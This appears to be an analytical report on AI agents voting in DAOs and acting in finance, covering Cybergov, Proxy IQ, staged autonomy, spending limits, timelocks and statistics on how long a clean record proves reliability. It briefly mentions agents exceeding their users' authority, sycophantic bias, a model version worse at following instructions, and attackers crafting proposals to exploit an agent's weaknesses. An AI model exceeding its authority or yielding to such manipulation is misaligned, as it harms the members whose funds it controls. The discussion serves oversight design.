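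Jedda says the first version of Cybergov evaluates whether a proposal looks good and cannot tell whether the team will deliver. It doesn't follow links to outside documents, because their contents can change after the vote, and it abstains when a proposal relies heavily on them. He also instructs the models to resist their tendency to be agreeable, which would bias errors towards yes. For the wallet grant, Cybergov would read the whole budget but wouldn't discover that the team had abandoned its last project unless the text mentioned it.

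### Applying a stated rule

Jedda can offer a verifiable record of what produced a vote, which a human delegate cannot. Cybergov calls the models from public servers and records a digital fingerprint of their inputs and outputs on the blockchain alongside each vote, so anyone can check which text and instructions produced the decision. A human delegate may publish reasons too, but nobody can check whether those were the real reasons. The record still can't show that the instructions were good.

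JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, is the largest organisation to have adopted a model for this kind of work. In January 2026 it replaced ISS and Glass Lewis, the firms that dominate advice on shareholder votes, with an internal tool called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) called Proxy IQ an AI-driven voting platform, and Hall wrote that JPMorgan had deployed "AI voting for $7 trillion in assets".

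JPMorgan's own memo describes a more limited role for the AI. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, reproduced by the law firm Cooley in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, so its role is advisory. It covers votes only at American companies, and the $7 trillion is the total the firm manages, not the value of the shares it votes. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the changeover would be complete in the first quarter of 2026. How much the managers still decide depends on how often they depart from the recommendations, which a launch memo cannot show.

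In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall sees the attraction as independence, because a model can apply a firm's own written principles without an outside adviser's agenda. He tested part of this by writing the principles of ISS, a proxy adviser, into instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and giving it 35 real shareholder proposals. It agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of them, which is good evidence that a model can follow a voting policy on ordinary proposals.

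Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing "stakeholder accountability" over "long-term shareholder value", noticeably shifted the agreement rate. Hall concludes that some of the ideology moves into the prompt. Whoever writes the instructions influences thousands of votes, and if the model is consistent, a badly chosen phrase will affect all of them.

If a DAO can state a rule completely, such as "no grant above 5 per cent of the treasury", it can write the rule into a smart contract and needs no model. A model is useful for rules that require judgement, such as "fund teams with a good record", but those are the hardest to check for consistency. The argument for letting a model decide is therefore strongest for decisions between these two kinds, where applying the rule requires interpreting some text but people would mostly agree on how it applies.

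### Acting before people can

Most DAO votes gain nothing from speed, though Event Horizon listed it among the advantages of its agents, which could complete a vote in minutes. Jedda designed Cybergov on the assumption that governance voting isn't urgent, and he wants it to wait a day or two so that proposers can finish their text. DAOs also impose delays on purpose. Han and colleagues report timelocks of up to several days for most proposals that pass, and of seven days or more for changes to core contracts.

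The best-known DAO emergency was the 2022 attack on Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project. The attacker used a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction, to borrow $1 billion and buy 67 per cent of the votes, then passed a proposal that took $182 million. An agent voting for the other members couldn't have outvoted the attacker, however quickly it acted. A delay before payment might have saved the money.

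Speed matters more in managing money. Suppose a treasury's investment is losing $10,000 an hour, and the people who could sell it will be asleep for eight hours. Waiting for them costs $80,000 if the model is right to sell, while selling costs $1 million if the model is wrong. On these figures, the model should act alone if its chance of being wrong is below about 7.4 per cent. Breeden's doubt that people can approve every agent action also supports autonomy.

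However, this result depends heavily on the eight-hour wait. If an employee on call answers within half an hour, waiting costs only $5,000, and the model would have to be wrong less than 0.5 per cent of the time. When milliseconds matter, financial firms already use conventional trading programs that are far faster than a language model. The case for letting a language model act is strongest when a decision requires reading, cannot wait for the person on call, and costs little to reverse.

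### Plans and closures

Other systems built on these arguments have produced fewer results. NEAR, another blockchain, has had the most ambitious plan. Rettig (2025), in *H-AI-L to the Chief*, described an "AI President" that he and others were building to govern NEAR, on the grounds that governance is important but exhausting. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, gives the stages as AI assistants, which would advise, then AI delegates, which would vote, and eventually an AI chief executive.

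NEAR Foundation has since announced that House of Stake, a system in which human token holders lock up tokens to vote, is in operation. House of Stake is also working with Stanford OpenLab on research into AI agents and human oversight, and plans to ask the community to evaluate prototypes. Neither announcement reports that an AI delegate has voted.

The Governatooorr, the delegate from Autonolas (also called Olas), is designed to vote. RNWY's registry entry *rira-yusvo80 by Olas* describes it as a service that votes autonomously on proposals, using language models and its users' preferences. The entry doesn't establish whether it is voting now, or with how many tokens. DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* describes another AI delegate that votes automatically before deadlines. This is also a developer's account of its own product.

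Shreves thinks the first wave of such tools, including Event Horizon, largely collapsed between September 2025 and March 2026. Event Horizon reported in October 2024, before it had any agents, that its members had used over $204 million in total voting power across several DAOs. Shreves mistakenly describes that figure as votes processed by its agents. The Arbitrum DAO cut its delegation to Event Horizon in June 2025, though Shreves writes that the delegation expired without renewal, effectively ending the project. The pool kept voting after the cut. Event Horizon recorded a vote of 317 to 64 on a treasury transfer that autumn, and Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* shows it taking part in a council election that ran until 4 December. It is unclear whether the agents still vote in late 2026.

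The other three closures on Shreves's list were about money. x23.ai, which summarised proposals and tracked delegates for 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025, and he quotes its explanation that it was looking for "healthier unit economics". Tally, whose software served more than 500 DAOs, closed in March 2026. Its chief executive said that "Gensler and Biden were just better for crypto", which Shreves takes to mean that DAOs spent more on governance while they feared Gary Gensler's Securities and Exchange Commission. Polkassembly, the main website for Polkadot's votes, went into archive mode after a referendum on its funding failed. x23.ai only advised, and Tally and Polkassembly mainly gave people a place to read proposals and vote, so none of these closures is evidence that a model voted badly.

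## The case for granting autonomy in steps

The closures are not evidence that models vote well, either. Event Horizon's agents voted with 7 million tokens from the start. People who want to grant autonomy in steps would start with much less and tie each increase to a condition. Some would wait for the agent to build a good record. Others would let an unproven agent act but require it to ask when unsure, or cap its spending.

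### From human scores to agents alone

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, set out a plan for moving a DAO from human decisions to machine ones. They start from a complaint about yes-or-no votes, which is that a team whose grant fails never learns whether voters disliked the idea, the budget or the timing. Their remedy is a method from design research called Question–Option–Criteria, or QOC. The DAO asks a question, lists the possible answers and gives each of its criteria a weight. Evaluators then score, from 0 to 100, how well each option satisfies each criterion. The total for option k is

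S(k) = Σ w(j) · e(k, j)

where w(j) is the weight of criterion j and e(k, j) is the option's score on it. The option with the highest total wins.

Suppose a DAO judges the two-million-dollar wallet grant on benefit to users (weight 40), technical feasibility (30) and financial sustainability (30). Funding the wallet scores 80, 70 and 30, for a total of 6,200. Refusing scores 30, 40 and 80, for a total of 4,800, so the grant passes. With weights of 30, 20 and 50, the same scores give 5,300 for funding and 5,700 for refusing, so whoever sets the weights can decide the grant even if someone else does the scoring.

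In the first step of the plan, members score each proposal, with scores weighted by voting power. Software can discard scores far from the average as possible manipulation, and it publishes a breakdown by criterion. In the second step, AI agents take over the scoring. The system identifies the groups with an interest in the proposal, such as users or technical experts, and creates at least one agent to represent each. Members see the agents' recommendation and make the decision. In the third step, the agents' total becomes the DAO's decision without review.

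The agents only advise through the second step, then decide every proposal from the third step on. Members still have some control through the criteria and weights, but the plan has no stage at which agents decide small grants and leave large ones to people.

Jansen and Verdot write that the balance could shift towards automation "if the AI proves reliable" and members come to trust its impartiality, though they say this level of trust does not exist yet. They don't specify how many decisions the agents must get right, what error rate would be low enough, or how to return to the second step if the agents do badly. Anjum and colleagues set the same condition and don't define it either.

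The outlier check could also remove the wrong scores. A delegate who discovers that the wallet team abandoned its last project might give feasibility a 10 when everyone else gives it a 70. The software would flag that score, even though it is the one the DAO most needs. If all the agents in the third step run on one model, they may make the same mistake, and the check would find no outlier.

Jansen and Verdot used three OpenAI models to test the scoring on 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between December 2023 and September 2025. They also gave each model penalty points for disagreeing with the DAO, with 1 point for rejecting a proposal that the DAO had accepted and 10 for accepting one that it had rejected. They did not compare the models with a program that always gives the same answer, but readers can work out how such a program would score, because the DAO accepted 70 of the 102 proposals.

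| Decision-maker | Proposals accepted | Agreement with the DAO | Cost of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 67% | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 55% | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52% | 76 |
| A program that accepts everything | 102 | 69% | 320 |
| A program that rejects everything | 0 | 31% | 70 |

Two simple programs that don't read the proposals would each have done better than every model on one measure. One that accepted every proposal would have agreed with the DAO more often, and one that rejected every proposal would have had a lower cost.

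This slightly understates GPT-5's performance. It accepted 34 per cent of the proposals that the DAO had accepted and 9 per cent of those the DAO had rejected, so it did distinguish between them to some extent. If a wrongful acceptance were penalised five times as heavily as a wrongful rejection, instead of ten times, GPT-5's total penalty would be 61 and it would beat the program that rejects everything. Jansen and Verdot concede that their ratio is subjective. The DAO's own decisions may also have been poor, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. The test cannot show that these models were ready for the third step.

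### Asking the owner

In a post on 21 February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a different condition, that an agent voting for someone should ask them when a question is important and the agent is unsure how they would vote. It would also give them the relevant context. Each person would have their own agent, which would learn their views from their writing, conversations and stated preferences. Buterin aims to save people's attention without the loss of influence that comes with delegating a vote.

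Buterin's proposal for personal agents is compatible with his earlier statements, although they sounded hostile to the idea. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* reports his warning that if an AI allocates funding, people will try to trick it into giving them the money. Two days before his proposal, he criticised a developer's agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He objects to one AI governing everybody, which he calls dystopian, and to agents that run for a long time without human input. A personal agent would serve one person and keep returning to them with questions.

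Buterin's alternative to an AI governor is an open market of models with human jurors to check them. He had explained the underlying idea in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. Many AI systems answer a large number of questions, people carefully answer a small sample of them, and the mechanism favours the systems that best match the human answers. People choose what to check in that design, whereas a personal agent chooses when to ask its owner, who therefore depends on its ability to detect its own uncertainty.

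For example, suppose an agent votes on 100 proposals a year and, without asking, would misjudge its owner's view on eight of them. It refers the ten it is least sure about to the owner. If the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, those ten might include six of the eight mistakes, leaving two wrong votes. If it can do this no better than chance, the ten will include 0.8 of a mistake on average, leaving about seven wrong votes. The owner answers ten questions either way and may not be able to tell which kind of agent they have, but they could find out by also checking a few of its confident votes at random.

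An agent can also be wrongly confident because its instructions are out of date. The delegate's January limit of 5 per cent of the treasury for any one team clearly allows the wallet grant, which is exactly 5 per cent, so the agent votes in favour without asking, even though the delegate has since changed their mind. A stricter rule requiring the agent to ask about every important question, even when it is sure, would catch this case but use more of the attention that Buterin wants to save.

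### Limits on what an agent can do

A limit can protect the owner even when the agent fails to detect its own mistake. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a system for small investors that combines several such limits. The user types a goal, such as buying a house in three years, and a model trained on market data, which is not a language model, proposes trades. No order reaches the broker until the user confirms it. Code also checks each order against fixed limits, including a default maximum of $5,000 per order. Other limits restrict how much of the portfolio one stock may take up and how fast the system may invest idle cash, and trading halts if the day's losses become too large.

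While the user has to confirm each trade, the model is only advising, and the limits are extra protection. They would matter much more if the developer removed the confirmation. The $5,000 cap applies to each order, so twenty orders could still move $100,000. The daily-loss halt would eventually stop a run of losses, but only after the user had lost money. A DAO that lets an agent approve grants of up to $100,000 has the same problem, because the wallet team could request its $2 million in twenty instalments. To prevent this, the DAO would also have to limit the total for each recipient and each month.

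Pishehvar adds a language model as a reviewer between the trading model and the user. The reviewer decides what to investigate and can look up news, earnings dates and recent prices. It can change a recommendation to buy or sell into a recommendation to hold, or attach a warning, but it can't propose a trade, reverse one or loosen a limit. Numerical rules determine most of its actions. It must block a trade if the company will report earnings within two trading days or if the share price has moved by 10 per cent or more in ten days, and it must attach a warning if the price has moved by 6 to 10 per cent. The code also works out which price rule applies and corrects the reviewer if it has applied the wrong one.

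He considers this design safe because a faulty reviewer can only reduce the number of trades that reach the user, but blocking a trade can also lose money. The price rule covers falls as well as rises. If a stock has dropped 12 per cent in ten days and the trading model recommends selling it, the reviewer must change the sale to a hold, and the user keeps a stock that may go on falling. Restricting an agent can therefore cause harm whenever inaction can. And if the reviewer stops working, trades that it would have blocked go through to the user for confirmation.

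A screenshot of the running system shows a partial failure of this kind. The earnings and news lookups had both failed, so the reviewer judged two stocks on price alone, but it disclosed the failure to the user.

The application has had no real users. Pishehvar plans a pilot with 10 to 50 people to record how often they confirm or override recommendations, and whether they agree with the reviewer. An organisation deciding whether to remove the confirmation step would need this kind of record. It would also need to know how the trades turned out, since users who confirm every recommendation may have stopped reading them.

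Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service run by a DAO, already uses bounded autonomy without a language model. Its Risk Stewards system lets appointed risk managers adjust settings, such as how much of a token people may borrow, without a full vote. A smart contract limits how far and how often they can change each setting, and members vote on anything larger. This saves members from voting on routine adjustments, but small permitted changes can add up. If a risk manager could raise a ceiling by half every five days, six changes in a month would raise it to more than eleven times its original level. A limit can also cause an error when two settings have to change together and the contract allows only one of the changes.

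A timelock doesn't limit what an agent can approve, so it helps only if someone checks the agent's approvals during the delay. If a DAO has a two-day timelock and its reviewers work only on weekdays, a payment that the agent approves on Friday evening will go out on Sunday evening before anyone has seen it. Reviewers also need alerts that distinguish unusual payments from routine ones.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, describes a general form for such limits. A permission rule takes the agent, its proposed transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". The rule can therefore account for how much the agent has already spent or whether its authority has expired. Expiry suits autonomy granted in steps. A DAO could issue a key that works only on the voting contract and stops working after three months, so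 the agent would lose its authority unless members renewed it. Members of the Arbitrum DAO, by contrast, had to bring a new proposal to take most of their tokens back from Event Horizon.

The tools for this are still immature. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents are final, although developers often use draft standards in working products. They also explain that it makes sense to put the limit outside the model because a simple rule-based program can be formally verified, or proved to do what its specification requires. Current methods can't do this for a large language model.

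### Rules in the prompt or in code

Writing a limit into a model's instructions is much easier than building it into a contract. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) compared the two approaches at Santander bank's AI laboratory. They generated 300 artificial cases, including credit applications, fraud alerts and sanctions checks. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, had to approve each case, approve it with conditions, decline it, escalate it or defer it until more information arrived.

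In the first arrangement, the model received the bank's policy as text and applied it by itself. In the second, code made some of the decisions. It escalated transactions that exceeded $1 million and had a risk score above 0.7, and it deferred files that were less than 15 per cent complete. For the remaining cases, the system generated three candidate answers before choosing one, and it sent back reasons that were too short or repetitive.

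Accuracy rose from 42 to 91 per cent, and the share of deferrals that gave a reviewer nothing useful fell from 27 to 7 per cent. A typical empty deferral recommended further review because the case was complex, without naming the missing document or explaining what would settle the matter. Such deferrals would also undermine Buterin's proposal, since an owner can't help an agent without knowing what it is unsure about.

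But the model did not get better at explaining itself. About 41 per cent of the deferrals it still wrote in the second arrangement were empty. The overall share of empty deferrals fell because the code wrote the others from a template that quoted the exact figures, and de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González gave all of these a perfect score by definition. The fall was statistically significant when the files were missing information but not in ordinary cases, partly because the model deferred so few ordinary cases in the first arrangement.

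The paper attributes the improvement to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model, but this can't account for the whole gain in accuracy. The code decided 33 per cent of the cases. Even if the model had previously got all of those wrong and the code got them all right, accuracy would have risen by only 33 percentage points, but it rose by 49. At least 16 points must have come from the other changes, such as generating several candidate answers. The experiments that removed these changes one at a time measured the quality of the explanations and the stability of the decisions, but not accuracy, so they don't show which change raised it. The correct answers also came from a set of rules that used the same risk scores, warning flags and completeness figures as the code, so the code could do well in the test and still do less well in a bank.

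Another result is more worrying for anyone who would rely on outside rules alone. The researchers reordered the information in a case and softened the language about risk, but left the numbers unchanged. This changed 33 per cent of decisions in the first arrangement and 26 per cent in the second. The code gives the same answer regardless of the wording, but it can't protect the cases it leaves to the model.

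The experiment is therefore a good argument for putting firm limits in code, but a weaker one for letting the model decide the remaining cases, because nobody could write a complete rule for them. It used one old model and invented cases, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

### What regulators have asked for

Regulators have so far relied on approvals and limits more than on an agent's record. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system takes a step only if the client approves it, and it doesn't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. Named solicitors are accountable for what it produces, and the firm must have insurance.

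Although these conditions divide the work sensibly, the client's approval is a weak check on legal quality. A plumber who is owed £3,000 can confirm the amount and decide whether suing the customer is worthwhile, but probably can't tell whether the claim form makes the right legal argument. The solicitors' responsibility and the ban on proposing case law have to protect against such errors.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, warns in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended. It suggests that firms consider where to require a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's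 access to tools and data in advance, require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them.

Gradual introduction is close to granting autonomy in steps. But none of these bodies specifies an error rate or a number of successful decisions at which a firm may drop human approval, so firms have to decide for themselves what counts as proof.

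### How long a record proves reliability

Suppose an agent makes n independent decisions, each with the same probability p of a serious error. The probability that it makes no serious error at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately

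p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time.

An agent needs about 3,000 decisions without a serious error to bring the upper bound on its rate of serious errors down to 1 in 1,000. A clean record on 156 contested DAO proposals would lower the bound only to 1.9 per cent, or about 1 in 50. The agent may never be wrong, but the record is too short to rule out that it is much less reliable and has been lucky. A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of decisions, so an agent with one error would need about 4,700 decisions to reach 1 in 1,000.

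How low the error rate has to be depends on the stakes. By the earlier inequality, a reviewer who never blocks a good payment stops being worth the cost once the error rate falls below c/(q·L), where c is the cost of a review, q the share of errors caught and L the loss from an error. Setting the upper bound equal to that figure gives the number of clean decisions an organisation should see before it drops the review:

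n = 3·q·L / c

For the same $500 reviewer who catches half of the errors, the figures are:

| Loss from a wrong payment | Error rate below which review isn't worth its cost | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | About 30 |
| $100,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

This condition is more useful than "until they prove reliability" because a DAO can use it to work out how many clean decisions each limit requires. An agent with 30 clean decisions could approve payments of up to $10,000 without review. It would need about 6,000 to approve the full $2 million of the wallet grant.

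Few DAOs will ever make 3,000 decisions. The 102 decisions that Jansen and Verdot collected from PowerDAO cover less than 21 months, and at that pace 3,000 would take about fifty years.

The formula also holds only if people notice every serious error. If they notice only half, a clean record of 3,000 decisions limits the true error rate to 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the agent needs twice as many decisions to reach the same limit. With grants, people may also discover errors late. A DAO that pays for two years of wallet maintenance won't know for some time whether the team will do the work, so this month's record mostly contains decisions that nobody can judge yet.

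### When the record stops applying

A large number of decisions may contain far fewer independent trials. An agent that approves ten monthly payments to each of 300 contractors has made 3,000 decisions. But if it judged each contractor once and repeated the answer, the record is closer to 300 trials, and the upper bound on its error rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

A new version of the model is a more serious problem, because the existing record covers only the old version. In the PowerDAO test, GPT-4-mini accepted nearly three times as many proposals as GPT-5 with the same scoring method. A DAO that switched from the older model to the newer one would have had a very different voter under the same name and key. A newer version can also be worse at staying within the user's instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

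An organisation can keep some of the record by running the new version on the old cases and having people study only those on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 20 of 3,000 cases, the review takes a few days. Agreement on the other 2,980 is good evidence that the new version handles familiar cases in the same way, as long as its training data did not include the outcomes. It doesn't show how the new version will handle kinds of cases that neither version has handled before. The organisation could also keep the old version for as long as the developer offers it, but it would miss improvements, including security fixes.

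A model's record on ordinary cases is a less reliable guide to unusual ones, even when the model stays the same. In the Santander experiment, the system with the outside rules in place was right in 91 per cent of ordinary cases. Accuracy fell to 64 per cent when the researchers moved many of the cases close to the thresholds in the rules, and to 39 per cent when they removed information from the files. The last figure is partly unfair, because they had fixed the correct answers before removing the information, and a careful bank would want to defer an incomplete file. Even so, anyone who had seen the system handle only ordinary cases would have expected it to do far better on the difficult ones.

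Attackers can also create unusual cases deliberately. Someone who wants to take money from a DAO can read the agent's public voting record, find a type of proposal it handles badly and write one. The calculation depends on future decisions being a fair sample of the same kind as past ones, and they aren't if an attacker chooses them.

### Building a record on small decisions

One reply is that low-stakes decisions can supply the trials. Suppose a DAO lets an agent approve grants of $500 without review. If the agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time and each error loses the whole grant, 3,000 decisions will produce about 60 errors and cost the DAO about $30,000. Paying a reviewer $500 per decision would cost $1.5 million. The DAO would also learn from the errors that the agent isn't good enough for larger sums. It would probably see the first few within a couple of hundred decisions and could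 stop the trial there.

An agent can also build a record without any authority. It writes down how it would decide, people decide as usual, and someone later compares the two. A DAO with few votes of its own could do this with proposals from many other DAOs. This costs little and puts no money at risk, but it has the same problem as the PowerDAO test, because an agent can agree with the people who decided and still be wrong. Someone has to review the disagreements and find out who made the mistake.

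The reply works best where small decisions resemble large ones. A bank that checks thousands of names against sanctions lists every day can quickly collect 3,000 decisions, and a false match on a small account looks much like one on a large account. Pishehvar's investors might confirm enough orders under $5,000 to show whether the system handles ordinary trades properly.

For grants, an agent's record on small requests is a less reliable guide to how it will handle large ones. A $500 grant may pay for a translation or a meeting, and the applicant has little reason to plan an elaborate deception. A $2 million request involves several years of work, a budget that takes skill to judge and enough money to attract a professional fraudster. A patient attacker might even submit honest small proposals until the DAO raises the agent's limit. Success with $500 grants is therefore a reason to try the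 agent on $5,000 grants, with people still checking a sample of its decisions, but not to go straight to $2 million.

Those checks would have to continue after the agent gains its new authority. If people examine 100 of its decisions at random each quarter and find no serious errors, they can put an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its rate of such errors for that quarter, even if its underlying model has changed. This wouldn't justify unreviewed payments of a million dollars, but it would reveal a sharp decline in performance. A key that expires each quarter would give members a regular chance to act on that decline. A DAO that makes only a handful of very large grants a year has too few decisions to sample. For those grants it would have to rely on spending limits, timelocks and people who read the proposals, even if the agent had handled small grants well.

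## How well models vote on DAO proposals

An agent can start its record by voting on proposals that people have already decided. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tried this with 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Their model chose the winning option in 92.5 per cent of cases, while the average voter did so in 76.6 per cent. Xia and colleagues call this the most systematic evaluation to date and conclude that current models "can already approximate median voter behaviour". But most of the 16-point gap comes from how the two figures were averaged, and on close votes the model did little better than chance.

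### What the model saw

The eight DAOs are Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura Finance. Just over half of the proposals come from Balancer and Aura Finance. The most common type, at 23 per cent, adjusts financial settings, such as how much users may borrow against a token. Requests for funding, like the wallet grant, make up 14 per cent. Capponi and colleagues don't report agreement for each type, so their results don't show how well the model judges grants.

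The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each proposal, software collected the text and options, the votes cast so far, the forum comments and the results of similar past proposals. It also calculated which option had led in each quarter of the voting period and whether support had arrived in a sudden burst. The model was instructed to choose the option that would maximise the organisation's long-term growth and to treat the running tally as only one piece of evidence. It then produced a choice and a written justification.

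So the model had to say what would be good for the DAO, but its score depended on whether it chose what the DAO chose. Apart from counting exact matches, Capponi and colleagues measured how much support the model's choice had among voters:

A = voting power cast for the model's option ÷ all voting power cast

S = voting power cast for the winning option ÷ all voting power cast

A averaged 91 per cent and S averaged 94 per cent. In about half of the proposals, the winning option had at least 99 per cent of the voting power. A delegate with 5 per cent of the votes could have voted either way on those proposals without changing the outcome.

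### Which voters the model beat

The model's 92.5 per cent is an average over proposals, whereas the voters' 76.6 per cent is an average over people who had voted at least five times. These averages can differ a lot even when they describe the same votes. Suppose nine proposals each attract ten voters, who all vote yes, and a tenth attracts 1,000 voters, who split 60 to 40 in favour. If each person votes only once, 63 per cent of voters choose the winning side, but the average agreement per proposal is 96 per cent. Turnout in the real data was similarly uneven, with a median of 145 voters per proposal and a mean of 1,143.

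The same paper allows a fairer comparison because it gives separate agreement figures for voters and for the model on four types of proposal. The two totals at the bottom of this table weight each type by its number of proposals.

| Type of proposal | Number | Voters chose the winner | Model chose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
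| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| All proposals | 3,382 | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| All except two-option proposals for a change | 829 | 69.2% | 72.4% |

On this basis, the model's lead over the voters is about 4 points. Most of the agreement comes from the 2,553 two-option proposals that call for a change, on which nearly everybody agreed. Without them, the model is still slightly ahead, matching the outcome 72 per cent of the time compared with 69 per cent for the voters.

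The labels in this breakdown are ambiguous, and one reading is more favourable to the model. A note under the original table says that "change" refers to what the proposal asks for, but the caption says the proposals are sorted by "decision type". If the label records what the DAO decided, the model approved 99 per cent of the two-option proposals that passed and rejected 64 per cent of those that failed. It would then have been right on 94.3 per cent of them overall, compared with 86.5 per cent for a program that approved everything, which would be evidence that the model can recognise a proposal that will fail. If the note is correct, readers can't work out how a program that always approves would have done, and Capponi and colleagues did not test one.

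The claim that the model beats the typical voter has another weakness. The paper sets out to compare the model with the median voter, but the 76.6 per cent is a mean, which a minority of habitual dissenters can pull down. A second comparison gives average agreement of 91.2 per cent for the model and 90.8 per cent for humans. Elsewhere in the paper, though, 90.8 per cent is the share of individual voters who chose the same option as the model. The median given for humans also matches a figure for the model, so this comparison may contain no human results.

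### Close votes

A vote matters most when the result is close. Capponi and colleagues call a proposal contested if the winning option had at most 60 per cent of the voting power. Fewer than one in twenty proposals, 156 in all, met that definition, and the model chose the winner in 54.2 per cent of them. It was right on 58 per cent of the 118 contested proposals with two options, but with so few proposals the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so random guessing can't be ruled out. The model also missed about 70 of the 156 winners, while the 3/n calculation requires no misses.

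Capponi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its advantage over typical voters "even under stricter evaluation conditions", but they don't report how often human voters backed the winning side on the contested proposals. People may also have found these hard to predict. In a vote that splits 52 to 48, nearly half the voting power backs the losing option.

On the contested proposals, the model's option averaged 45.3 per cent of the voting power (A) and the recorded winner only 37.4 per cent (S). If the winner were always the option with the most voting power, A could never exceed S. So on at least some of these proposals, the recorded winner did not have the most voting power.

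Quorum rules could explain this. A proposal with 99 per cent of the votes in favour still fails if too few people take part. The final outcome is then "no", with only 1 per cent of the voting power behind it, so a nearly unanimous vote counts as contested. An error in the data could have the same effect. If missed quorums are the reason, 54.2 per cent understates how often the model agreed with most voters, because some of its misses were proposals that almost every voter supported.

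On the contested proposals, an average of 67 per cent of individual voters chose the same option as the model, although those voters held less than half of the voting power. People who think large holders have too much influence might see this as a reason to trust the model more, but the count of voters is unreliable because one person can vote from many wallets. Event Horizon had to deal with fake accounts in a pool of fewer than 200 voters.

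These results suggest that an organisation considering bounded autonomy could let a model vote on routine proposals and refer close ones to a person. That would be fairly safe, but mainly because the routine votes would have gone the same way without the model.

### The running tally and the training data

The model could see which option was winning. A program that copied the leading option just before voting closed would match nearly every outcome without reading the proposal, so a high score under these conditions doesn't show much judgement.

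Capponi and colleagues therefore also had the model vote at the start of voting, when it had the proposal's text, the proposer's reputation and similar past cases, but no tally or forum debate. Its choices still matched 91.7 per cent of outcomes. The model changed its choice on 134 proposals between the start and the end. If each change either gained or lost a match, the later information gained about 80 matches and lost about 54.

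This is good evidence that the overall score does not depend on copying. It is weaker evidence about close votes, because there is no separate result for contested proposals without the tally. The model evidently didn't copy the leading option on contested proposals when it could see the tally, or it would have scored above 54 per cent.

GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included some of these decisions and their results, since DAO votes and forum threads are public. Capponi and colleagues give no dates for the proposals and did not check for overlap with the training data. If the model had memorized the results, it should have done well on contested proposals too, so memorization is unlikely to explain its whole score. It could still explain part of the score, and a test limited to proposals made after the model was trained would show whether it does.

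### Why most proposals pass

A model can match most outcomes without judging proposals well, because DAO votes are one-sided. In *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier studied 127,281 proposals from October 2020 to November 2023 on Snapshot, the main website for voting off the blockchain. The first option listed received 70 per cent of the voting power on average.

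They then separated three features that often occur together. Options that the proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. Options to approve the proposal had a 27.1-point advantage, and options listed first had a 7.7-point advantage over those listed second.

Part of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's voting power reduced the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points. Other voters may be following the author's lead, since Snapshot normally shows how each person has voted while voting is open. The author voted first in 54 per cent of proposals with at least ten voters. But the author may also have already known what other members wanted, or have written a proposal that deserved to pass. Balietti and colleagues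 stress that their data show associations and cannot separate these causes.

Proposers also tend to revise or drop proposals that do badly in forum discussions, so mostly those they expect to pass reach a vote. For this reason alone, a model that has learned to approve well-argued proposals will agree with the DAO most of the time. The PowerDAO test had the same problem, since accepting every proposal agreed with the DAO's decisions more often than any model did.

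Balietti and colleagues found a smaller author advantage, of 27 to 33 points, in the largest financial protocols, where more is at stake and more people vote. Several of the DAOs that Capponi and colleagues chose are large financial protocols, so their voters may follow authors less than the Snapshot average suggests. However, the advantage for approving options was larger in the largest financial protocols, at 45 to 52 points.

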